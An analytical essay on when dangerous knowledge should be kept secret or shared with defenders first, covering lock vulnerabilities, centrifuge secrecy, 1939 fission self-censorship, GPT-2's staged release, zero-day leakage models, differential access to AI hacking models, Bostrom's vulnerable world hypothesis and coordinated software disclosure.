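This case for secrecy is weaker if attackers would have the knowledge even without publication. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes the method as a rediscovery. Locksmiths had reportedly known about it for more than fifty years, and burglars and students had passed versions of it around, but the people who bought the locks did not seem to know. Blaze first circulated the details quietly among locksmiths, police and security specialists, then published them after seeing signs that they were spreading underground.

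Many locksmiths wrote to complain that everyone already knew about the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints cancelled each other out. They are easier to reconcile if "everyone" means locksmiths and experienced burglars, since plenty of tenants are presumably in the Goldilocks zone, able to follow instructions they would never have worked out themselves.

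About twenty years later, in a thread that begins *I was recently reminded of this*, Blaze gave a fairer version of the locksmiths' argument, which was that fixing the locks would be hugely expensive, so everyone was better off if nobody talked about the problem. Blaze rejected this argument but conceded that keeping quiet "kind of worked" for about a hundred years.

However, secrecy probably made the fix more expensive. Safer designs existed, but customers who didn't know about the risk had little reason to choose them, so builders kept installing vulnerable locks. The expense of replacing locks in existing buildings was a reason to keep quiet, but anyone choosing new locks needed the warning. By 2003 the method was already spreading among attackers, so publishing it seems to have been the better choice.

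For uranium enrichment, what matters most is whether a defence exists. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether anyone should have published research on enrichment in the 1960s, when it might have helped countries such as India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities. There is no adequate protection against a nuclear bomb, and a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better shelter. Since defenders would have gained almost nothing, even modest help to attackers would have tipped the balance against publishing. (Shevlane and Dafoe do note that the spread of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, because attackers have to fear retaliation.)

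It was less clear how much secrecy could achieve. Burr (2015) uses declassified documents to describe how the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1960 and 1961 to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that they could keep the secret but thought it was "worth trying". About fifteen years later, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the technology, and his network later supplied it to Iran. Pakistan also had to buy equipment through secret procurement networks, because the stolen knowledge was not enough by itself.

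The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and found that more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that governments should put more effort into reducing the demand for nuclear weapons.

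Kemp's evidence suggests that secrecy gave less protection over time. It does not show that publishing in 1960 would have been harmless, since the technical barrier was still high. Even a temporary delay can be worthwhile when defenders lose almost nothing from secrecy.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers who want to publish sometimes argue that another group will soon publish the same result, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe leave both arguments out of their analysis, although they do count the chance that an attacker would make the discovery independently. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups could each make a dangerous finding, and each publishes because the other nine might, the finding comes out even if all ten would prefer to withhold it.

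Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on uranium fission from Nazi Germany. Szilard and several colleagues proposed that journals should receive papers, to establish who had made each discovery, but delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately.

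Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed to delay a paper showing that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris then published the same result, and Fermi felt there was no longer a secret to keep.

Joliot's group also declined to join the plan. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such an agreement. If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Like Fermi, they thought laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. But when they did their experiment, only the Columbia group was doing a similar one, and Columbia had offered to wait by the time they turned down the plan.

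According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history of the atomic bomb project, physicists went on publishing fairly freely for about another year. In the spring of 1940, American scientists set up a committee to review sensitive papers, and journal editors sent it any they were unsure about. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth judged it very successful.

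Around the same time, the Columbia group withheld its finding that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists later gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, because their own measurement was misleading. If Columbia had published its result, the German physicists might have avoided the mistake.

This history supports Shevlane and Dafoe's rule where a field has some chance of reaching an agreement. But suppose a group knows that a rival outside any agreement will publish the same finding on Monday. Withholding it would protect nobody after Monday, and the group might do more good by warning defenders before then or publishing a defence alongside the finding. Taken literally, the rule still requires the group to stay silent because it would want everyone else to do so, which seems wrong in this case.

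The exception is narrow, though. Szilard pointed out to Fermi that the French paper did not give the number of neutrons released per fission, the crucial number for a chain reaction, so there was still something to withhold. It seems reasonable to apply the exception only if a rival's publication is nearly certain, would reveal the same information and would happen whatever one did. The French could not have met that standard in 1939.

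### Two earlier models

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why security experts disagree about secrecy. Computer scientists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's answer, which classifies disclosures by how much they help each side:

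| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

Enrichment research in 1960 belongs in the military cell. The master-key method is harder to place. It looks like information sharing if many attackers didn't yet know it, and closer to the open-source cell if most already did.

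Swire attributes the difference between armies and software companies mainly to repetition. A hidden defence works best against a first attack, but hackers can easily attack the same firewall or mass-market program many times and learn from each attempt. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this makes counterfactual possession more likely, meaning that attackers would obtain the knowledge even if it were not published.

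Swire also argues that disclosure is more useful when there is no private way to reach defenders or make them act, as can happen when a product has many users. An army, by contrast, knows who its own people are and can order them to improve their defences. But Swire thinks open-source advocates underestimate how often secrecy helps, because disclosure sometimes informs attackers and doesn't always lead to better defences.

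Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that might help terrorists. For general information, such as data about how a system performs, they model terrorists searching for weaknesses to attack while the government and the public search for weaknesses to repair. Releasing more information speeds up both searches. The government generally benefits more from releasing information when it and the public are better at using it. If terrorists are much better at searching, any release is harmful.

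Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a US border programme that used fingerprints to identify known terrorists. Outside researchers analysed public data on fingerprint readers and found an exploitable weakness in the system, along with a way to reduce the problem. The programme began adopting a version of their solution. Its managers had never considered this weakness, so they did not know to ask for that expertise. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that sharing general information only with selected experts will often miss the people who could have helped.

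For information about a specific target, they identify two opposing effects. Releasing it makes terrorists more likely to know about the target, but it can also make an attack less likely to succeed. If terrorists attack whenever they know about the target, the chance of a successful attack is

k × s

where k is the chance that they know about it and s is the chance that their attack succeeds. This is a simplified version of Shapiro and Siegel's one-target case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release would halve s from 60 to 30 percent.

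- If it also raises k from 10 to 40 percent, the chance of a successful attack doubles from 6 to 12 percent.
- If terrorists probably know about the target already, and k only rises from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of a successful attack falls from 48 to about 29 percent.

Shapiro and Siegel suggest checking whether a weakness is easy to observe. Anyone can see hazardous chemicals travelling by rail near the US Capitol, for example, whereas finding a blind spot in an airport detector would take research. They also think disclosure helps most when a private owner would otherwise do too little to fix a weakness. US power companies became serious about stockpiling spare parts for vulnerable substations only after many articles drew attention to the risk.

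Deciding whether to publish information about a weakness is harder when there is more than one target, because better protection at one site may lead terrorists to attack another. Fear of a political backlash could also bias officials towards secrecy, even where openness would save lives. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 US homeland security officials, 53 percent thought a backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and terrorists then attacked it.

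Shapiro and Siegel are more favourable to openness than Shevlane and Dafoe, partly because they consider different attackers. A small terrorist cell can't match the research capacity of a whole society, but a hostile state might come much closer. Shapiro and Siegel also assume that the government's side can usually act on what it learns, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with cases where no good defence exists. In all three models, a benefit to attackers is not enough to justify secrecy.

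### The language model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an AI model that could write plausible passages of text, but withheld the larger versions. OpenAI worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released those versions in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

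OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of its model to show that malicious groups could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI's delay lasted several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published its own model, Socher accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed open access to guard against them.

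A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and develop tools to detect it. They published the code, gave the larger trained models to researchers who asked by email, and released those models to everyone several months later.

The Brown replication is good evidence about people with similar training and access to computers, but much weaker evidence about a small-time fraudster. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the whole population of potential wrongdoers matters, including those who could not have built the model themselves. By publishing their version, the students also made it available to these people, who might otherwise have had to wait longer because of OpenAI's delay.

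The comparison with software delays is also weak because a software company can use the month to write a patch, but there is no similar fix for people's habit of trusting what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to exploit social habits like this. In 2019, for example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be disruptive for everyone to stop.

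Detection could partly substitute for a patch, and Grover was useful for detecting its own writing. But when its developers filtered out the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such articles. As with Cunningham's forged letter, anyone who has the detector can use it this way, so Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

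Some critics also said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Within months, Grover and a model from Salesforce gave users more control over the text. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should assess the line of research a paper belongs to, since later work may remove the weaknesses of any one model.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that the immediate danger was smaller than the company had feared, though fake text is hard to trace, and the staged release may have prevented some misuse. Propagandists did later use much better models, as OpenAI had feared. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from using its models, and that none appeared to have gained a significantly larger audience by using them.

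### Accidents and the other benefits of openness

Shevlane and Dafoe's main framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents, such as a disease escaping from a laboratory with poor safety standards, and wider effects such as unemployment or military instability. In an appendix, they suggest treating careless users much like attackers, by asking whether publication would make them more likely to cause harm. But with accidental harm, unlike deliberate misuse, researchers can sometimes fix the technology itself. If a text generator tends to produce racist passages, for example, its developers can delay publication until they have corrected the fault.

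The framework also omits every benefit of openness unrelated to security. Publication speeds up science, contributes to economic growth, and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore say their analysis should be only one input to a decision about publishing. Research that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing if these other benefits are large enough.

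Shapiro and Siegel include some of these benefits in their model. A US law requires facilities that handle certain chemicals to report what they store, partly because people have a right to know about dangers near their homes. The government has greatly reduced public access to these reports because of concerns about terrorism, although terrorists can still read the warning labels on the trucks and rail cars that enter the facilities.

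## Why help defenders first and restrict access meanwhile?

The case for giving defenders access first, and limiting everyone else's access in the meantime, has four premises:

1. If everyone got access at once, attackers would gain more than defenders.
2. A good defence is possible, but it takes time to build and install.
3. Restriction delays attackers, and delays defenders by less.
4. Defenders use the extra time.

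If all four premises are true, and the restriction does no more harm than it prevents, access should stay limited until the defence is in place. None of the premises is true of all dangerous knowledge, so anyone proposing a restriction has to argue for each of them in that particular case.

### Is open access worse than the alternative?

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors help show whether attackers would gain more from openness than defenders would. But someone choosing between open and selective release also needs to know how many defenders selective release would leave out. The zero-day formula can illustrate this.

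Suppose again that a program has 100 flaws and that attackers and defenders each put 20 units of effort into finding them, which leaves 16 expected zero-days. A new tool adds 20 units to the effort of whichever side has it. The expected number of zero-days rises to 24 if both sides get the tool and falls to 12 if only defenders do. Open access is worse here than no access, so giving the tool to even a few defenders would be better than giving it to everyone.

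Now suppose that both sides start with 60 units. Open access cuts the number of zero-days from 24 to 16. Giving the tool to defenders alone would cut it to 12, but only if every defender got it. A selective release would have to deliver two-thirds of that benefit to match open access, which would be hard for a programme with few trusted partners. Restriction is much harder to justify when open access would help defenders more than attackers, even if restriction keeps every attacker out.

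### If no defence is coming

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom says that a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to do enormous damage. It closes when people can afford a technology that prevents the damage, or when they lose the ability to cause it. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom suggests that no protective technology may be possible against nuclear weapons.

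A temporary restriction relies on the vulnerability eventually being closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once attackers have some piece of knowledge, there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster each month until a defence arrives two years from now. The chance of at least one disaster is about 21 percent if attackers get the knowledge today, and about 15 percent if a restriction delays them by eight months.

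If the defence never arrives, the chance of a disaster passes 70 percent within ten years of attackers getting the knowledge. An eight-month restriction only delays the start of that period by eight months. The delay has some value, since most people would prefer a disaster to come later and somebody might think of a defence in the meantime. But the usual case for a temporary restriction fails, because defenders have no protection to put in place before it ends. Anyone who still wants the restriction is in effect proposing a permanent one and should defend it as such.

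A permanent limit seems justified only if the possible harm is very large, the lost benefits are small, and the limit can last. Bostrom's example of research to discourage is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Easier enrichment would remove one of the main barriers to building a nuclear bomb, and the benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear power, would be small by comparison. A bomb also requires material that is hard to make, so governments can control that material and need not rely only on restricting knowledge.

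If something dangerous can be made from ordinary ingredients, limiting it permanently would require keeping the idea secret forever. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and calls censorship a stopgap at best, because others can make the same discovery. Permanent limits are therefore more plausible for materials, equipment and services than for information.

Governments can also misjudge which side a technology will help. US agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Encryption helps some criminals, but a permanent ban would have blocked one of the best defences in computing.

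The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. One sensible response is to give each restriction an expiry date, so that its supporters periodically have to show that a defence is still on the way or argue for a permanent limit.

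### How much time does restriction buy?

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) discuss the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. For AI, one limit on this period is the progress of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Past trends suggest they are about eight months behind the most advanced models. A hostile state might catch up sooner by developing its own model or training one on a restricted model's outputs.

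Eight months may be long enough to fix a particular flaw but is probably too short to replace a country's old hospital computers. A restriction can be useful even if it ends before the defence is ready. Bostrom argues that a one-month delay could matter if a technology is dangerous every month until the defence arrives. In the invented example above, such a delay lowers the chance of disaster from about 21.4 to 20.6 percent, which would be a large gain if the disaster could kill millions of people.

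But restriction can also slow the defence. If the eight-month limit shuts out researchers who would have worked on a defence, and the defence takes 34 months instead of 24, attackers have the knowledge for 26 months before the defence is ready, compared with 24 without the restriction. The benefit of the restriction depends on how much longer it delays attackers than defenders.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. When many people can each release something on their own, some will misjudge the risks, and any one of them can make it public. Bostrom and others call this the "unilateralist's curse". If ten groups hold a secret and each has a 5 percent chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. With 50 groups, it is about 92 percent. Asking people to keep quiet adds to the problem, because they usually want to know why, and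 the explanation may reveal the secret.

Bostrom thinks that scientists' known attempts at self-censorship have mostly been half-hearted and ineffective. He adds that successful attempts might never appear in the public record, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

### How much can leak?

Giving something only to defenders is less useful if attackers can get it from them. Let q be the share of what defenders receive that leaks to attackers, perhaps through theft or a dishonest employee. If a release adds x units to the defenders' effort, it adds qx to the attackers', and the expected number of zero-days becomes

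(A + qx)(N − D − x) / N

For a small release, this changes at a rate of (q(N − D) − A)/N for each unit that defenders receive. The release therefore lowers the expected number of zero-days only if

q < A / (N − D)

With 100 flaws and 20 units of effort on each side, the threshold is 20/80, or 25 percent. This derivation does not appear in Garfinkel and Dafoe's article, but it relies on their model's assumptions, including that the number of flaws is fixed and that defenders repair every flaw they find.

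Larger releases can tolerate somewhat more leakage, since the extra effort also helps defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found with the leaked tool. The exact threshold is A/(N − D − x), or 33 percent for a release of 20 units:

| Share that leaks | Attackers' effort | Expected zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No release | 20 | 16 |
| 0% | 20 | 12 |
| 10% | 22 | 13.2 |
| 33% | 26.7 | 16 |
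| 50% | 30 | 18 |
| 100% | 40 | 24 |

If everything leaks, selective release has the same effect as open release. For small releases, the threshold reaches 100 percent when A + D equals N, the point at which equal gains stop favouring attackers.

Leaks matter most when attackers are weak. If attackers have only 5 units of effort and defenders have 20, a small release does harm once about 6 percent of it leaks. If attackers have 60, the threshold is 75 percent. Strong attackers already find most of the flaws a leaked tool would show them, and they lose a lot when defenders repair those flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway.

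The threshold also depends on repairs. If defenders fix only a share r of the flaws they find, and only the number of usable flaws matters, the threshold for a small release becomes rA/(N − rD). In the example with 20 units on each side, it falls from 25 to 11 percent if defenders fix half of what they find. If they fix nothing, it falls to zero, so in this model even a well-guarded release can only do harm.

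In practice, q is hard to estimate. It measures how much ability leaks, which can be very different from the share of recipients who are careless or dishonest. If a company gives copies of a model to 50 trusted organisations and a thief steals one copy, only 2 percent of the recipients have leaked, but the thief has the whole model. The company can limit leakage more easily by keeping the model on its own computers and letting defenders send requests, because it can then cut off a stolen account.

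### Will defenders use the time?

This approach assumes that defenders will use their head start. The assumption is easy to overlook because a restriction can work perfectly and still leave defenders unprepared. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with China's response to Covid-19. Strict lockdowns kept the virus largely under control for about two years, but Chinese vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA vaccines, and many elderly people did not take them. A wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

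In software, repair lags behind AI-driven discovery partly because both developers and the people who run the affected systems have to test each patch in case it breaks something. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. If restricted access produces thousands of new reports for the same few maintainers, they may spend much of the extra time sorting them.

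Ee and Kraprayoon recommend a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US government's effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Governments would choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit the way those defenders work, and send engineers to install them. For example, a US health research agency is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a digital copy of a hospital's systems for testing.

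Without this kind of help, the defenders who most need extra time may be the least able to use it. Hospitals, water utilities and ports often have old systems and few security staff. They are also a small and fragmented market, so security companies have little incentive to build products for them. AI companies have set up programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a powerful model to selected organisations, but Ee and Kraprayoon argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access to a model into protection for the organisations that need it most.

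### Getting the defence first

Besides restricting access, another way to give defenders a lead is to influence which technologies people develop first. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as the principle of differential technological development. It calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural disasters or other technologies.

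Bostrom argues that the order of inventions matters even if, as people often object, everything that can be invented eventually will be. If a weapon and the defence against it are both inevitable, it is better for the defence to arrive first, or for the gap between them to be short. He also argues that scientists who say their own work makes no difference, because someone else would do it, should stop if they are right, since the work would be a waste of time and money.

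Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

- *Defensive technologies* protect people from a danger, as a vaccine does.
- *Safety technologies* make a risky technology less dangerous, as a shut-off valve does for a gas boiler.
- *Substitute technologies* provide a similar benefit at lower risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal-fired power station.

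The vaccine, valve and solar panel examples are illustrations added here. Sandbrink and colleagues point to low-emission energy as evidence that governments can deliberately change the order in which technologies develop. They think the approach can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. The later, peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the principle but still requires that people can foresee or identify what a technology will do and can change the timing of its arrival. It finds that both are sometimes possible.

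Slowing a technology down is often harder than speeding up protection against it. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, quotes its warning that delay may be difficult unless the field is led by a single developer or a handful who coordinate. Speeding up protection does not depend on this, because one funder can pay for better vaccines whatever everyone else does. But Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that markets supply too little safety, because much of it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Nielsen thinks Bostrom has not solved this problem and suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

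Nielsen makes the same criticism of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin published an essay in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). The essay introduced defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which is close to Bostrom's principle but puts more emphasis on speeding up protection than on slowing down danger. Buterin (2025) restated the idea a year later in *d/acc*, arguing that people should build technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority.

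Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Cheap devices detect the virus in the air, most buildings already filter their air well, and laboratories everywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when a device detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. This is enough to end the outbreak without forcing the rest to do the same.

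Buterin wants to avoid central control because central authorities can also be a source of danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which took a long time to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air. Arguments for helping "defenders" first usually depend on whoever chooses the defenders being competent and well-meaning. Buterin would prefer tools that protect people even when the choosers are neither, such as air filters, which are much more useful for protection than for attack.

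He also thinks that attempts to hold back technology cannot work forever, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. But rivals do not always rush. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind holds off unless it catches up with the leader. This gives the leader a reason to guard its technology, since a leak could help its rival catch up.

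The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that protective technologies might take decades to develop, while dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, so somebody would also have to slow its arrival. He responded with proposals for legal liability, including making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners a strong reason to secure their equipment.

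Even Buterin, a leading advocate of acceleration, would accept a temporary restriction if protection were coming too slowly. If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, for example, might need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running.

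### Promoting, managing or denying access

A developer with a finished AI model has less influence over the order of inventions but can still decide who uses it. In 2025 Ee, Kraprayoon and their colleagues introduced the term *differential access* for shaping access to AI models with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. Their framework has three levels:

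| Level | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, or ones that attackers can already get from open-weight models | Everyone, or many defenders, with active help to adopt the tools | Attackers can use whatever is openly available |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities, and some higher-risk ones | Defenders whose identity the developer has checked and whose use it monitors | Complicated to run, and may limit adoption |
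| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities | A few carefully vetted organisations | Most defenders never use the model directly |

The developer first assesses what the model can do, then decides what it wants to protect. It also considers how securely each group of defenders could use the model and how much other people depend on that group. A firm whose software runs in thousands of companies might get access before a small shop, because fixing a flaw in that software protects all the firm's customers.

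Defenders are supposed to benefit at every level. If a model is too dangerous to share, its operator can use it to test other organisations' defences and give them the results. A hospital could learn about its weaknesses this way without having a tool that someone might steal. In the leakage threshold, denying access keeps q low but also limits the help that reaches defenders. Promoting access raises both, which makes sense when attackers already have something similar and a leak would add little.

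Denying too much access is also a risk under the framework. If attackers get similar abilities from another source while defenders have nothing comparable, restriction has left defenders worse off. Organisations that are important but poorly run are difficult cases. A water utility with one part-time technician may need help more than a large bank does, but it is also more likely to leak a password. For such organisations, a finished security product or a service run by someone else is probably safer than direct access to a model.

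### The vulnerable world

All of these proposals leave some attackers able to act. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the strongest case for going much further. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

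Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that nuclear bombs had been easy to make from common materials. Szilard, who in reality tried to keep fission research from Nazi Germany, would have had little hope of keeping the method secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The government might have confiscated the materials too late to save many cities. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but nobody knew this before doing the research.

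The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation between states.
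- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If any of them could destroy a city with common materials, neither secrecy nor deterrence would be enough.

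Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require far more effective policing and global governance. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while software looked for suspicious behaviour. Monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Building such a system would take years, and a black ball might arrive with only days of warning, so governments might have to prepare the system before they knew they needed it.

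He does not say that governments should do this. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says the hypothesis gives only one reason for surveillance, which other considerations could outweigh.

The main objection to worldwide surveillance is that it could itself be a catastrophe. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post whose author is not very confident in its conclusions, argues that such surveillance would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Bostrom admits this danger and suggests designs in which several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the system. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. These replies show only that the risk might be manageable, since a government that wanted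 to abuse the system could start by removing the safeguards.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković makes two further objections. One is that invention need not be random, because researchers could map how technologies depend on one another, identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. This would help, but a detailed map of the most dangerous technologies would be an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can create information hazards of this kind.

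Ćirković's other objection is that oppressive control may create the people it is supposed to stop. The objection is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. By the same reasoning, doubling their number might not add much to the risk. The danger of tyranny seems the stronger objection.

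Nielsen describes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much stronger government. Nobody knows which kind of world we live in, and the answer may partly depend on what people do. For example, whether a molecule or microbe can start a pandemic depends on people's immunity as well as on biology, so better defences could make the world less vulnerable.

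For decisions about restricting information, Bostrom's narrower proposals are more useful than the collar. He suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines. These measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while, but they don't require watching the whole population.

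### Can defence make things worse?

Some critics doubt that more defence always makes people safer. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, points out that a country with better bunkers might be more willing to start a war, and that an enemy might attack before the bunkers are finished. Missile defence raises the same worry, because a system that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972, partly for this reason.

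The worry is most serious when a defence protects one side from the consequences of its own attack. A state with biological weapons could use a secret vaccine to protect its own people, but it would have no such advantage if every country could make the vaccine. Similarly, a patch that a company sends to all its customers does not make any of them more willing to attack the others. Sharing defences widely therefore removes much of the problem, although a government that expects a war may not want to share them.

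The essay also argues that few technologies are purely defensive. Tools for predicting unrest could help a government prevent violence or crush a justified uprising. Methods that make an AI system harder to manipulate also make it harder for dissidents to evade a dictator's surveillance software. Defensive technology tends to preserve existing arrangements, including bad ones.

The essay argues that most defensive technologies still do more good than harm, because people broadly agree about much of what needs protecting. Almost everyone, for example, wants fewer fires and pandemics. It suggests that even a tool that isn't purely defensive can be worth releasing if it would protect many people and its misuse would harm relatively few. But with surveillance and censorship tools, the government that holds them may be the main threat to the people it is supposed to protect, and giving that government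 access first would then help the attacker.

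## Why does disclosing software flaws often help defenders?

Computer security has more practice than any other field in giving defenders dangerous knowledge first. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed time for a repair, and then tells the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It applies the argument for helping defenders first on a small scale, because the maker gets a head start and the restriction has an end date. Software suits this approach because a maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines.

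### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In early 2017 a security researcher found a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, and reported it privately to the toolkit's developers. On 6 March the developers announced the flaw and released a fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes what happened next at Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency. The Department of Homeland Security alerted the company, and its staff patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers broke in through it on 13 May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. It took Equifax until 30 July to notice them and shut the application down.

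| Stage | Who knows about the flaw | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | The researcher, and anyone who found it separately | Attackers who found it separately |
| Private report | The maker as well | The same attackers |
| Patch | Also anyone who compares the new version with the old | Skilled attackers, on machines without the patch |
| Publication | Everyone | Many more attackers, on machines without the patch |
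| Installation | Everyone | Nobody, on machines with the patch |

The Struts patch was released at the same time as the announcement of the flaw, which is common. Attackers gain most just afterwards, when many of them know about the flaw and few people have installed the fix. According to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, break-ins usually begin at publication, increase as knowledge of the flaw spreads, and decline as people update their machines or attackers lose interest. Earlier research that Rescorla cites found that break-ins are fairly rare while attackers have only a description of the flaw, and increase dramatically once tools for exploiting it are available.

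But once a flaw is disclosed, attackers who were already using it in secret lose access to every machine that gets the fix. Whether disclosure helps defenders overall therefore depends mainly on how quickly they install fixes and how many attackers already knew about the flaw or would have found it anyway.

### Why ninety days?

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised the 90-day deadline. For over a decade before that, its researchers had let software makers choose when to publish. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore began to publish after 90 days even if no fix was ready. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 flaws on these terms, and only 95 had become public before users could get a fix.

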